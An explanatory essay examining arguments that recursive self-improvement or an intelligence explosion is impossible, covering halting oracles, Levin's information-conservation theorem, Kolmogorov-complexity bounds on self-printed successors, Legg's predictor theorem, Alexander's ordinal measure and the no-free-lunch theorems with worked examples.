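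Holloway's 2018 Mind Matters article, *Human intelligence as a halting oracle*, gives a more ambitious account of what minds do. It takes up Jonathan Bartlett's proposal to model the human mind as a halting oracle, which can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. No program can do this, so a mind that could would not be a program. One objection is that people cannot solve every halting problem, since a programmer can write a loop that stops only if some unsolved mathematical problem has a particular answer. Holloway replies that minds may be *partial* halting oracles, which answer only some of these questions, but still more than any program could.

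The idea of a partial oracle is coherent, because removing a single question from the set that a full oracle can answer still leaves a set that no program can answer in full. Holloway also describes a use for a partial oracle. Suppose a computer tries to invent a piece of software by testing every possible program until one gives the desired result. Many candidates never stop, and with an oracle the computer could discard them in advance. Without one, it can still avoid getting stuck by running a little of each program in turn, but the search is very slow. Holloway therefore suggests that an unusually fast search could be evidence of an oracle.

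An ordinary program can also speed up such a search by recognising common kinds of endless loop. To show that people are partial oracles in Holloway's sense, someone would have to show that no program could match their answers. A list of correct answers cannot show this, because some program can print any finite list. The best evidence would be a person who produced far more digits of Ω than their upbringing, education and luck could explain, and Holloway does not point to one.

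In the forum thread *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*, Holloway said that programmers reliably write code that stops, which would be surprising if they were not halting oracles. The computational biologist S. Joshua Swamidass answered that programmers often fail, and that they deliberately guard against endless loops when writing programs. In a later thread, *Halting Oracles And Law of information Non Growth*, a participant joked that their dog is a partial halting oracle because it knows that a ball thrown uphill will stop.

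Swamidass also claimed that halting oracles are logically impossible, but Holloway had the stronger argument on this point. The usual proof involves a program that uses the oracle to predict whether it will halt, then does the opposite. This shows that no program can be a halting oracle. Holloway pointed out that it rules out all oracles only if programs can carry out every possible process. Another participant noted that Turing introduced oracles as a consistent idea for studying what computers cannot do.

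But this is only a possibility, and when Swamidass asked for evidence, Holloway replied that the claim was true by definition, because he defined intelligence as whatever can create this kind of information from scratch. A definition cannot show that people have intelligence in that sense. In a later article for Mind Matters (2019), Holloway wrote that if the human mind surpasses the limit set by the halting problem, it is a halting oracle. That conditional is correct, but it leaves open whether the mind surpasses the limit.

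Levin's work does not support this argument's distinction between minds and machines. The inequalities cover computation and chance, so they separate minds from machines only if minds are something other than computation and chance, which is the point in dispute. The Independence Postulate covers minds as well, and Levin used it, among other things, to reject Gödel's suggestion that mathematicians have a power that machines lack. A critic can accept the inequalities and reject the postulate, as Holloway in effect does, but the special status of minds is then an extra assumption.

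### Does a photocopier create information?

Holloway's premise about machines also has a problem. In *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*, a forum member, apparently Dan Eastwood, pointed out that two identical things have high mutual information, and that mindless processes make near-identical things all the time. Water molecules resemble one another, and one fire starts another much like it, so if only minds could create mutual information, every fire would have to be designed.

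Holloway conceded that copying seemed at first sight to contradict the law, and promised a formal answer. The answer was that if a function F makes a copy B of an object A, then F must already contain the information in A:

I(F:A) ≥ I(B:A).

The user dga471 replied in *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway* that a copying function F needs only one line of code, setting each symbol of B to the matching symbol of A. The same line will copy a billion random numbers or all of English Wikipedia, so it can hardly contain much information about either. This reply is right, because if A is a million random bits and F is a hundred bits long, I(F:A) is at most about a hundred bits, while I(B:A) is about a million.

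Holloway then gave a better answer. Because the copying function receives A as input, we should start with the information that F and A together have about A, which copying cannot increase. But this does not explain how two sheets of paper that shared no information before the copying could share a million bits afterwards.

Copying is consistent with Levin's theorem because the theorem keeps b fixed. Suppose a copier starts with a million random bits on one sheet and a second sheet that is blank. If b is the text on the first sheet, the copier has a million bits of information about b both before and after copying, because it has the sheet itself from the start. If b is the content of the second sheet, copying changes b from nothing to a million bits of text, and the theorem does not compare information about one string with information about another. A machine can even toss a million coins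 and record the results twice, which produces a million bits of mutual information between two records that did not exist before.

Holloway eventually reached the same explanation on the forum and admitted applying the law too widely, but maintained that this way of producing mutual information does not apply to real biology. The admission matters for the article on AI because its central premise, that no mixture of rules and chance can create mutual information, is false as stated. A member called glipsnort gave everyday counterexamples in *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway*, such as the temperatures on neighbouring streets, which carry information about each other because they have common causes.

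One could repair the premise by saying that rules and chance cannot increase information about a target fixed in advance. The argument would then need minds that can, so a person would have to learn about some definite thing without observing it, hearing about it or working it out from what they already know. The designer of the road sign does not do this.

### What a self-improving AI would have to do without

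Levin's theorem does put a limit on a closed loop. Let s be the program that starts the loop and sₙ its nth successor. A short program can compute sₙ from s and n by running the loop n times, so

I(sₙ:b) ≤ I(s:b) + K(n) + c.

For a million generations, K(n) is about twenty bits or a little more, so if the original program has no information about the digits of Ω, its millionth successor will have almost none either. Tossing coins along the way could help only through the kind of luck described above.

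A system that can open the box is not in a closed loop, and lacking Ω puts it at no disadvantage to people if the Independence Postulate is true. Good's forecast does not require machines to do something that no human can do. If Holloway were right about minds, people would have one ability that machines lacked, so machines could not surpass people at *every* intellectual activity, as Good expected they would. An intelligence explosion could still happen unless AI research depended on that ability, and Holloway's articles do not show that it does.

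The theorem imposes no practical limit on many other targets, because a short program can produce them. The pair (a,b) is at least as complex as a, up to a constant, so I(a:b) exceeds K(b) by at most a constant. A program of a few thousand bits can print the first trillion digits of π, so even a perfect copy of those digits has at most a few thousand bits of information about them. A system that starts with the program can produce all the digits without gaining any information about them. A short program could also list every theorem with a proof under a million pages long by checking all possible proofs, though it would not finish in any useful amount of time.

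Levin remarks that "Kolmogorov information is not the only desirable commodity", and the 1984 paper mostly leaves out how long programs take to run. Suppose two programs print the same excellent chip design, one after an hour and the other after a billion years. Both have the same mutual information with the design, up to a constant, but an engineer could use only the faster one.

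## Can a program build a successor more complex than itself?

Levin's inequalities limit what a program can learn about some target outside itself. A simpler objection needs no target. It treats the successor as a string of symbols and asks how complex that string can be. Suppose a program p runs without any input and prints another program, q. Then

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c,

where the constant c depends on the programming language but not on p or q.

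The proof starts with the shortest program that prints the text of p, which is K(p) bits long by definition. A short instruction added in front of it runs that program and then runs whatever it prints. The combined program prints q, and its length is K(p) plus the length of the instruction. The shortest program that prints q cannot be longer than this.

If p reads an input x, a program that prints q may have to contain x as well as p, and the limit on K(q) rises to K(p) + K(x) + c. A camera or an internet connection can supply an enormous x, so the bound matters only when p receives no outside data.

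### A rising model number

People often state the bound without its constant. In 2008, Mahoney posted a list of arguments against recursive self-improvement to the SL4 mailing list, including the claim that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. This is false as stated. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample in the same thread, a machine that prints a copy of itself with a model number in its memory increased by one.

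Suppose machine 1 prints machine 2, machine 2 prints machine 3, and the series never ends or repeats. Only finitely many machines are no more complex than machine 1, because there are only finitely many short programs. The series must therefore eventually reach a machine more complex than machine 1. The machine that printed the first such machine is itself no more complex than machine 1, so it printed something more complex than itself.

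The gain is tiny, however. The bound for a single step would allow an extra c bits in every generation, or a million times c after a million generations. But, as with the closed loop discussed under Levin's theorem, a short program can produce machine n from machine 1 and the number n alone, so

K(machine n) ≤ K(machine 1) + K(n) + c,

with a slightly different constant. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, and marking where the number ends takes a few more. A standard code needs at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits in total, which is about 30 for a million and 41 for a billion. Apart from the constant, the millionth machine is more complex than the first by no more than four characters of text. The same limit applies to any closed series of programs, whatever each generation changes, provided that none of them tosses coins.

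De Blanc's machines don't get better as their model numbers increase, so complexity can rise without progress. Complexity can also fall from one machine to the next, as it does at machine 1,048,576, which is simpler than most of its neighbours because its number can be written compactly as 2²⁰.

Thomas McCabe replied on the list that the example was correct but that complexity is not what matters for AI. A billion PCs can do far more than one PC, but McCabe expected their complexity to be within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's. If the PCs are identical, the difference is about 40 bits.

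### Mahoney's model

The draft paper that came with the program Mahoney announced in September 2008 formally defines recursive self-improvement. As Yampolskiy describes the definition, a goal is a function G that assigns a score to every whole number. A program receives a time limit t, and its output after t steps is read as a number, or as zero if it has not finished. The program has the goal G if more time never lowers its score and eventually raises it. For program Q to improve on program P, both must have the goal, and Q must score higher than P under at least one time limit. The special input −1 makes a program print another program. P₁ is recursively self-improving if it prints P₂, P₂ prints P₃ and so on forever, with each program improving on the one before.

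Very simple programs can do this. Suppose the goal is to print the largest possible number. Given a time limit t long enough to finish, P₁ prints t, P₂ prints 2t and P₃ prints 3t. On the special input, each prints a copy of itself with the multiplier raised by one. This is de Blanc's machine with the model number used as the multiplier, and it can go on improving forever.

Mahoney proved that the complexity of Pₙ is at most of order log n. The reason is the same one that de Blanc's machines gain so little. Yampolskiy infers from this bound that self-improvement is possible in theory but could add very little knowledge in practice.

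The practical conclusion does not follow, for two reasons. First, "of order log n" treats the complexity of the first program as a constant, which might be a trillion bits if that program is a large AI model. Second, the result limits only how fast complexity grows, and the score can grow much faster, even in Mahoney's own model. In the example above, Pₙ prints nt, so its score under a given time limit grows in proportion to n while its complexity grows only with log n. After a million generations, the score is a million times higher and the program is about 30 bits more complex.

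The definition is also too broad. Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, objected that a program rewriting itself is not really different from a program working on its data. Mahoney agreed that, under the paper's definitions, a self-improving program is no different from any program whose output improves with more time.

Mahoney then returned to agents that use no outside information, and specified that they must know their goal and be able to test their own progress towards it. Computer-aided design of faster computers would count, but machine learning, human education and evolution would not. The bound on complexity applies well to such agents, but it doesn't cover machine learning, which accounts for much of how AI systems actually improve.

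Mahoney also lists an argument that does not involve complexity, namely that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent one would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy presents the claim about producing such an agent as a proof by contradiction. He supposes that a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. Because the rewriting was part of the solution, the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption.

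This proof counts everything a program will eventually bring about as something it can already do. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares this kind of reasoning to concluding that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

The part about testing is harder to dismiss. Mahoney proposed using problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. A machine that could never factor the product of two 1,000-digit primes can still check an answer by multiplying the proposed factors. Mahoney doubted that this was enough, because people believe such problems are hard only because many have tried and failed, so solving one shows only that an agent is slightly better than those who failed. But an agent that factors larger and larger numbers in the same time has become better at factoring, whether or not anyone has proved that factoring is hard. This test can't show whether the agent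 has become more intelligent in general, because it measures only one skill.

### Does a better predictor have to be more complex?

A critic who wants to turn the bound on complexity into a bound on intelligence has to connect the two. @atroyn, who defined intelligence as skill at predicting the world, tried to do so in 2023. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and answers the argument, which is that a more intelligent program must "express more of the world's complexity" and must therefore be more complex itself. On this argument, a program cannot print anything more intelligent than itself because it cannot print anything more complex.

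In support of the connection, @atroyn says that no program simpler than p₁ could predict equally well, because p₁ was supposed to have the minimum complexity for its level of intelligence. If this assumption is true, part of the argument holds, because any better predictor also predicts at least as well as p₁ and so cannot be simpler.

But p₁ would have to be an extraordinary program. Several commenters on the post noticed this assumption, and one thought the first AI in the series, which humans would write, was unlikely to meet it. Another gave the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred measurements of the ball's path and fills the gaps with straight lines. A second computes the path as a parabola from the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity. If each measurement consists of three 32-bit numbers, the first program holds 9,600 bits of data.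 The second needs only five such numbers, or 160 bits, and predicts the path better. If the first program also contained a short routine for fitting curves, it could print the second without any new data, so its successor would be simpler and predict better.

Even the simplest program at its level might improve itself in a sense. Another commenter noted that it could go through what we would call recursive self-improvement before each prediction. It could write a successor, let that successor write another, and report the last one's answer. The whole process, seen from outside, is still one program whose complexity never changes.

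DaemonicSigil, who wrote the post, rejects the connection altogether. The complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest description of how it turns observations into predictions, and for an ideal predictor that description can be short. Ray Solomonoff's recipe, for example, is to consider every program that could have produced the observations so far, halve a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and predict by weighted vote. The recipe fits in a sentence, though no computer can follow it exactly and a real system would need an approximation. A bad predictor can be arbitrarily complex, because it takes information to specify exactly how it goes wrong.

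The same is true of chess. A program that searches every line of play to the end is short and plays perfectly if it has time to finish. Adding a list of a million positions, each with a randomly chosen move that the program must play, would make it far more complex and much worse at chess.

### A civilisation in 400 bits

These examples show that a better program can be simpler. An entire process of improvement, from no intelligence to a great deal of it, might also need almost no complexity. *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a program that simulates evolution by creating 10⁴⁴ organisms (one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth), making them compete, and printing the winner. Later organisms may be far more intricate than the first, but the winner is no more complex, up to a constant, than the program that sets the rules of the tournament. A few million random changes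 to the winner's genes would make it much more complex, but would probably kill it.

Yudkowsky then imagines a 400-bit program that produces a universe in which life evolves, becomes intelligent, develops science and spreads across galaxies. The whole universe has a complexity of at most about 400 bits. A single mind in it could be far more complex than its entire civilisation, because a program that prints only that mind has to specify where to find it. Yudkowsky says the Earth is more complex than the universe as a whole for the same reason. Few people would conclude that the single mind is more capable than its civilisation.

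If such a program is possible, the critics' premise that greater intelligence requires greater complexity is false. Nobody has written one, but Yudkowsky believes it is possible because our universe seems to follow laws short enough to write on a sheet of paper. The figure of 400 bits is a guess that ignores the possibility of complicated starting conditions, but the argument only requires a starting point much less complex than the minds it produces seem to be. More modest examples already exist, such as programs that learn a board game by playing against themselves.

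Yudkowsky also addresses a more technical version of the objection. A program that solves the halting problem for all programs of up to N bits must have a complexity of at least about N. A closed system cannot raise its complexity, so it seems to need outside information to solve more of these problems. Yudkowsky agrees that no closed system can solve them all, but the reply about random bits also applies here, since raising a system's complexity does not by itself enable it to solve more of them.

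Yudkowsky also doubts that observation would help much with mathematics. A closed system with unlimited memory could simulate every experience it might have, along with its own reactions, and learn any mathematics those experiences would have taught it. Looking at the actual stars would mainly tell it where in the universe it was.

### How far does Legg's theorem rescue the objection?

One precisely defined kind of ability does require complexity. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post, who thought @atroyn might be "onto something", pointed to a theorem by Shane Legg. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg 2006) is about programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of bits and guess the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn *every* sequence of complexity up to n must have complexity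 of at least n, minus a constant.

For any predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence that p never learns. Each bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the earlier bits, so p gets every bit wrong. A program can generate this sequence using only p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must be more complex than n, so K(p) must be greater than n − c.

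The theorem and the bound on successors together make the critics' argument valid for this ability. A closed loop that starts from a program with a complexity of a million bits cannot produce a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to two million bits, unless it runs for an absurd number of generations. Such predictors do exist, and Legg describes one that has the number of programs of up to n bits that generate endless sequences built into it. No program can compute this number for every n. If one could, a short program could construct the predictor from n alone, and the theorem would be false.

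The theorem requires complexity only of a predictor that can learn every sequence up to the complexity limit, so it doesn't prove @atroyn's idea that a predictor must contain the complexity of whatever it predicts. A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of zeros, even if the first billion bits are random. A short program that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same random million bits forever, because it gets those bits from the sequence itself.

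The sequences that simple predictors cannot learn are also, in Legg's words, "practically impossible to compute". Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate quickly enough, meaning that beyond some point the first n bits always take fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one whose output matches those bits to predict the next bit. A sequence can defeat this predictor only if every program that generates it needs at least 2ⁿ steps to produce the first n bits, for infinitely many values of n. When n is 1,000, that is about 10³⁰¹ steps, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

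So a simple program, which a closed loop could contain from the start, can eventually learn any sequence that a real computer could generate at a reasonable speed. It would be useless in practice because it takes far too long to make a prediction, but adding complexity is only one possible way to make it faster.

A critic could include speed in the measure of complexity. Legg notes that the theorem still holds after this change, as long as flipping a bit takes little computation, but the bound on successors does not. Suppose a program's complexity is the length of the shortest program that can print it within an hour. A short program that runs for a year may then print a successor far more complex than itself, because no short program can print that successor within an hour. The critic needs both results to hold for the same measure. Both hold for ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, but the sequences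 that require complex predictors are then ones that no real computer could generate for long. When the measure includes time, the theorem is more relevant to real machines, but a closed loop can raise its complexity by computing for longer.

Legg also shows that, in any consistent formal system that can express such claims, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a given level of complexity once that level passes some threshold, even when the predictor does learn them. Legg estimates the threshold at around 1,000 bits and infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This is a serious obstacle for an AI that refuses to build a successor without a proof of its powers, but an AI can still build successors if it tests them, as human engineers do.

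### Designers that know their creations are truthful

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) compares designers with their creations using ordinals rather than Kolmogorov complexity. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes ω, then ω + 1. Programs can serve as codes for many of these ordinals, and an agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than all those whose codes it recognises as genuine. Suppose that agent A knows agent B's code and knows that everything B believes is true. A can write a program that lists every code B recognises, and can be sure that each is genuine. That program is the code of an ordinal greater than all of B's, so A ranks above B. Since ordinals cannot decrease forever, there can be no endless series of agents in which each knows the code and the truthfulness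 of the next. Alexander concludes that an intelligence explosion is "not a foregone conclusion", but does not claim to have ruled it out.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the agents have eternity to think, draw every logical consequence of what they know, never believe anything false and receive nothing from outside. A designer with that much time can work through everything its creation would ever conclude, so a successor that reaches the same conclusions a million times faster ranks no higher. The measure also leaves out ordinary skills such as chess, where programmers have written programs that they cannot beat, even though they know the code. And the designer has to *know* that its creation is truthful. A company's tests may show that its language model is usually right about mathematics, but that falls well short of knowing that the model is truthful.

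A creation might also learn from the world after its designer has finished. Alexander answers that someone could tell the designer everything the creation has observed. But this compares the creation with a better-informed designer than the one who built it. Alexander does accept one way around the theorem. If two designers each write part of a new system's code and keep their part secret from the other, neither knows all of the code, and the new system could be more intelligent than both.

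## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out general intelligence?

Bounds on complexity concern what a program contains, and critics then have to connect that with intelligence. The no-free-lunch theorems are about how well a method performs, which is much closer to what people mean by intelligence. They also apply outside a closed loop, because they cover methods that collect data as they run. If they supported the critics' conclusion, it would hold even for an AI that runs experiments.

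Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the version for search. A search problem is a function f that gives each point in a finite set X a value from a finite set Y. For example, the points might be alloy recipes and the values the strengths of the resulting alloys. The searcher cannot see the function, so it picks a point, learns the value there, and uses everything it has seen so far to pick the next point, never repeating one. Its performance can be measured by any score that depends only on the values it has found, such as the highest.

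If X has |X| points and Y has |Y| values, there are |Y| to the power |X| possible functions. The theorem is about the average over all of them, with equal weight for each. For any two search methods a and b, any number of looks m and any sequence of values d,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible f, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a finds exactly the values d in its first m looks at f. On this average, a method that climbs towards higher values finds them no sooner than one that heads downhill or picks points at random.

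### Eight functions

Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points. There are eight such functions, written here as their values in order: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. The goal is to find a 1 by checking at most two points. Someone who checks the first point and then the second fails only on 000 and 001. Someone who checks the third point and then the first fails only on 000 and 010. Every order of checking succeeds on six of the eight functions.

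Reacting to the first value doesn't help either. If the first point is 0, the function must be 000, 001, 010 or 011. The second point is 1 in two of these, and so is the third. In larger cases too, each possible value is equally common at every untried point among the functions that fit what the searcher has seen, so the values already seen don't help predict the others.

Now suppose the values never fall from one point to the next, which leaves only the functions 000, 001, 011 and 111. A search that starts at the last point finds a 1 on its first try in three of the four functions, while a search that starts at the first point does so in only one. The search methods are the same as before, but one is now much better because the set of problems has changed.

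Wolpert and Macready count the points a search evaluates and leave running time out of their results, so the theorem does not rule out a program that runs a million times faster. The theorem also covers only "black-box" search, in which the searcher knows nothing about the function except the values it has seen. A program that knows the rules of chess, or an engineer who can read the plans of a bridge, has more information than that. Wolpert and Macready answer that people often ignore such knowledge in practice, for instance by using the same route-planning program for every set of cities.

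Two methods with equal average performance can also differ on individual functions. One might beat the other by a wide margin on a few functions and lose narrowly on many others. Wolpert and Macready mention this possibility but say that very little is known about it.

### Learning from examples

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, had already proved a version for learning. A learner receives examples of a function's values and has to predict its values at other points. Only those predictions are scored, since a learner could get the examples right by memorising them. If each prediction is scored as either right or wrong, then for any two methods there are "as many" functions on which the first has the lower expected error as functions on which the second does, provided that functions with a larger difference in error count for more.

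In the eight-function example, suppose the first two values are both 1. A learner who expects the pattern to continue predicts another 1, and is right if the function is 111. A learner who expects it to break predicts 0, and is right if the function is 110. Both functions are on the list, so neither learner has an advantage.

Wolpert applied this to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the method that best predicts the part held back. Averaged over all functions, cross-validation does exactly as well as anti-cross-validation, which keeps the method that predicts worst.

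The result depends on how error is measured. In a working paper, Wolpert (1995) notes that some methods do better than others on average under squared error. In the example above, predicting 1 gives an average squared error of ½, because the prediction is exactly right half the time and wrong by 1 the other half. Predicting ½ gives a squared error of ¼ every time. Hedging therefore lowers the average error even with no assumption about the problem, but the improvement comes from caution and has little to do with insight.

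### Chollet's argument

In a 2017 essay quoted in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely*, Chollet used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. Because no algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems, he argued, "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". In his examples, Go programs only play Go, an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a person's is specialised in being human. If Chollet is right, there is no general ability for a machine to keep increasing.

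Rewriting a program cannot raise its average performance over all possible problems, even with outside data. So the argument depends entirely on the third premise, that greater intelligence requires a higher average.

That premise can't be right, because the average is the same for a physicist, an octopus and a random number generator. If only a rise in this average counted as an increase in intelligence, then humans would be no more intelligent than the first fish, and no AI system would ever have been more intelligent than another. The argument would therefore rule out increases in intelligence that have already happened, as well as an intelligence explosion.

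Chollet's weaker claim, that every intelligence is specialised, could be true without much weakening the case for an intelligence explosion, because AI research is itself a specialism. If a machine could design better AI researchers, and those designed better ones still, the cycle of improvement would work even if the machines were very bad at unrelated tasks.

The essay also makes an argument that doesn't use the theorem. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's summary that at present "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck" to human intelligence. On this view, much of what people can do comes from their civilisation, and no single human brain has designed an intelligence greater than its own. Chollet expected progress to continue at a linear pace. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, agreed with parts of the essay in a 2017 blog post but disagreed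 about the pace, because scientists use the results of science to do more science. For example, quantum physics helps people build computers, and computer simulations help physicists. The pace of progress is a reasonable thing to argue about, but it depends on how research works, not on the no-free-lunch theorems.

### From a fixed guess to Solomonoff induction

Replying for MIRI, Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but says that some methods are still more general than others in a sense that matters. He ranks several ways of predicting a sequence of coin tosses.

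The narrowest rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. No other rule does better if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but if the coin has a different bias, this rule keeps giving the wrong probability no matter how many times the coin is flipped.

Laplace's rule of succession is broader. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

This starts at ½ and rises to 5/6 after four heads in a row. With a couple of hundred tosses, the rule does about as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it does just as well on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.

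A person is more general still. If the sequence keeps repeating HTT, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of about ⅓ for heads, whereas a person soon sees the pattern and predicts each toss with near-certainty. Solomonoff induction, an idealised weighted vote among programs, is the most general of these predictors and could learn any sequence that a short program generates.

Each of these predictors handles more kinds of environment than the one before, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be perverse to deny that this is an increase in generality. If every sequence is equally likely, none of them beats 50–50 guessing on average, because there is nothing to learn from earlier tosses. Even after a thousand heads in a row, someone who still considers all sequences equally likely has to give tails a 50% chance on the next toss.

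A broader method does do worse in some cases, but the loss can be very small. As Yudkowsky puts it, this may not be a free lunch, "but it's not all that expensive". Suppose that a predictor loses log₂(1/p) bits whenever it gave a probability of p to what then happened, so that always saying 50% loses one bit per toss. On a thousand tosses of a fair coin, Laplace's rule loses on average about four bits more than always saying 50%. Since a fair coin makes every sequence equally likely, this is also the average extra loss over all possible sequences. On a thousand tosses of the 73% coin, Laplace's rule loses about 154 bits fewer than always saying 50%.

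Chollet doubts that a newborn human brain would survive for more than a few days in the body of an octopus. Yudkowsky concedes that the part of the brain that controls movement may be as inflexible as the fixed 73% rule. But people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they have learned to fly planes, which did not exist in the environment where humans evolved. Humans have also walked on the Moon. This is evidence of broad but not unlimited ability, because it depended on the Moon having enough in common with the Earth for scientific reasoning to keep working there.

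In the reaction that Yudkowsky quotes, Aaronson calls the theorem the trivial statement that nobody can beat brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem, and says that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign". AISafety.info, a site that answers common questions about AI risk, argues that artificial general intelligence is "only required to perform well in one universe", the one we live in.

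### When is one method better than another?

These replies assume that real problems are not a fair sample of all possible ones. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show exactly when this matters. If every function in a set is equally likely, all search methods perform equally well if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the points always gives a function in the set.

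The full list of eight functions and the smaller set 001, 010 and 100 are both closed under permutation. In the smaller set, every method needs two looks on average to find the 1. The four non-decreasing functions are not closed, because they include 001 but not its rearrangement 010.

Igel and Toussaint then proved a version for functions that are not all equally likely. No method has an advantage if and only if any two functions that differ only in where their values occur are equally probable. The result therefore still holds if some values are more common than others, but not if some arrangements of the same values are more likely than others.

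Sets of functions that are closed under permutation are rare. With three points and two values, 15 of the 255 possible non-empty sets are closed. With ten points and two values, 2,047 of about 10³⁰⁸ are closed. This is weak evidence about real problems, because people don't choose problems by drawing sets at random. Igel and Toussaint go on to ask whether the rare closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice.

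They answer that in most real search spaces, values rarely jump from one extreme to the other between neighbouring points. Any such limit on steepness means the set is not closed. For example, a person who takes one step usually ends up at nearly the same height, but shuffling the heights on a map would put mountain peaks next to ocean trenches.

If this condition fails, the only guarantee is that some method does better by some measure, which Igel and Toussaint call a "free appetizer". This doesn't identify the better method or how much better it is. Wolpert and Macready had already warned that the mere existence of structure cannot justify choosing a particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to reflect the actual structure. They supported this by proving a further no-free-lunch result, that all methods perform equally when averaged over all possible ways of assigning probabilities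 to functions.

So the fact that the world isn't random doesn't settle the matter by itself. But the knowledge that a searcher needs can be quite vague. Suppose that someone knows only that the three values run in one direction, not whether they rise or fall. That adds 100 and 110 to the four non-decreasing functions. Each point now has the value 1 in three of the six functions, so the first look does equally well at any point. But the choice of the second point can matter, because checking both ends finds a 1 in five of the six functions, while checking the first point and the middle one finds a 1 in only four.

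### How much does it help to expect simplicity?

One could try to assume as little as possible by expecting only that simple functions are more likely than complicated ones. Solomonoff's prior does this precisely. It gives each function a probability proportional to

2^(−K(f)),

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the function's table of values, given the points and the possible values. A function that needs a 20-bit program is about a thousand times as probable as one that needs 30 bits. Up to a constant factor, this is the same as choosing a program by tossing coins and seeing which function it outputs.

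*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) proved that some search methods outperform others under this prior if there are enough points. The proof uses functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a short program can describe the function however many points there are. If it is at a typical point among a million, the program needs about 20 bits to specify where. Shuffling the points turns one function into the other, but the prior makes the first more probable, so the permutation condition fails.

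The advantage over random search turned out to be at most a constant factor. Whatever method the searcher uses, the expected number of looks needed to find the highest value still grows in proportion to the number of points. Needle functions are again the reason, since they are simple enough to have non-negligible probability under Solomonoff's prior. Finding an arbitrarily placed needle among a million points takes about half a million looks on average, because the zeros along the way give no hint of where it is.

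That constant factor could be enormous, though. Everitt and colleagues calculate that for a search method with a 100-bit description, their general argument guarantees only that the method must check a fraction of the points on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In a space of a million points, that is far less than one point, so the guarantee has no practical effect. They warn against overstating the result, which they say leaves room for large differences between methods.

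Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, likewise found a "(possibly small)" free lunch for learning from examples under Solomonoff's prior. They doubted that even the best algorithm would do well without good training data. Everitt and colleagues nevertheless think that simplicity is a better guide in learning and prediction than in search, where the searcher has to use each evaluation both to learn about the function and to try the point that seems most likely to be the best.

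There is still some limit on what intelligence can do. A burglar who can only try combinations on a safe gains nothing from being a genius, except perhaps by guessing how the owner chose the number. If curing a disease were like this, with every wrong drug failing in the same way, a superintelligent chemist would also have to try drugs one by one. Intelligence helps if drugs that are nearly right work slightly, or if the chemist can study how the disease works. A theorem about averages can't show which case applies to a particular disease.

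### Why expect a structured world at all?

The replies to Chollet rely on the world being orderly. The obvious evidence for this is past order, which is evidence of future order only if the future resembles the past, and that is what needed justifying. This is the problem of induction, usually credited to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the theorems for learning as, loosely speaking, a formal version of Hume's worry.

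Wolpert illustrates the problem with two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms. Smith's have usually won in the past. One forecaster predicts that Smith will go on winning, and another that Jones will suddenly take the lead. If all possible universes count equally, the two forecasters do equally well on average, even if Jones's algorithm is random search. In an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert concludes that anyone who fits a model to data to predict new cases relies on an assumption about the physical universe.

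Many theorems in machine learning seem to contradict this, because they guarantee a low error whatever function the learner faces. Wolpert replies that these theorems start from a known function and average over the datasets it might produce, whereas a real learner has one known dataset and doesn't know which function produced it. Applying such a guarantee to the learner's situation requires an assumption about which functions are likely.

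Solomonoff's prior is one such assumption, and Wolpert does not accept it as a refutation of the theorems. If researchers assume that simple functions are more likely, some algorithms will do better than others, which is consistent with the theorems. Wolpert also finds it odd that scientists often argue about whether to favour simple theories, but nobody objects to testing theories on data that played no part in forming them. That practice also needs an assumption about the world, and nobody has managed to write that assumption down mathematically.

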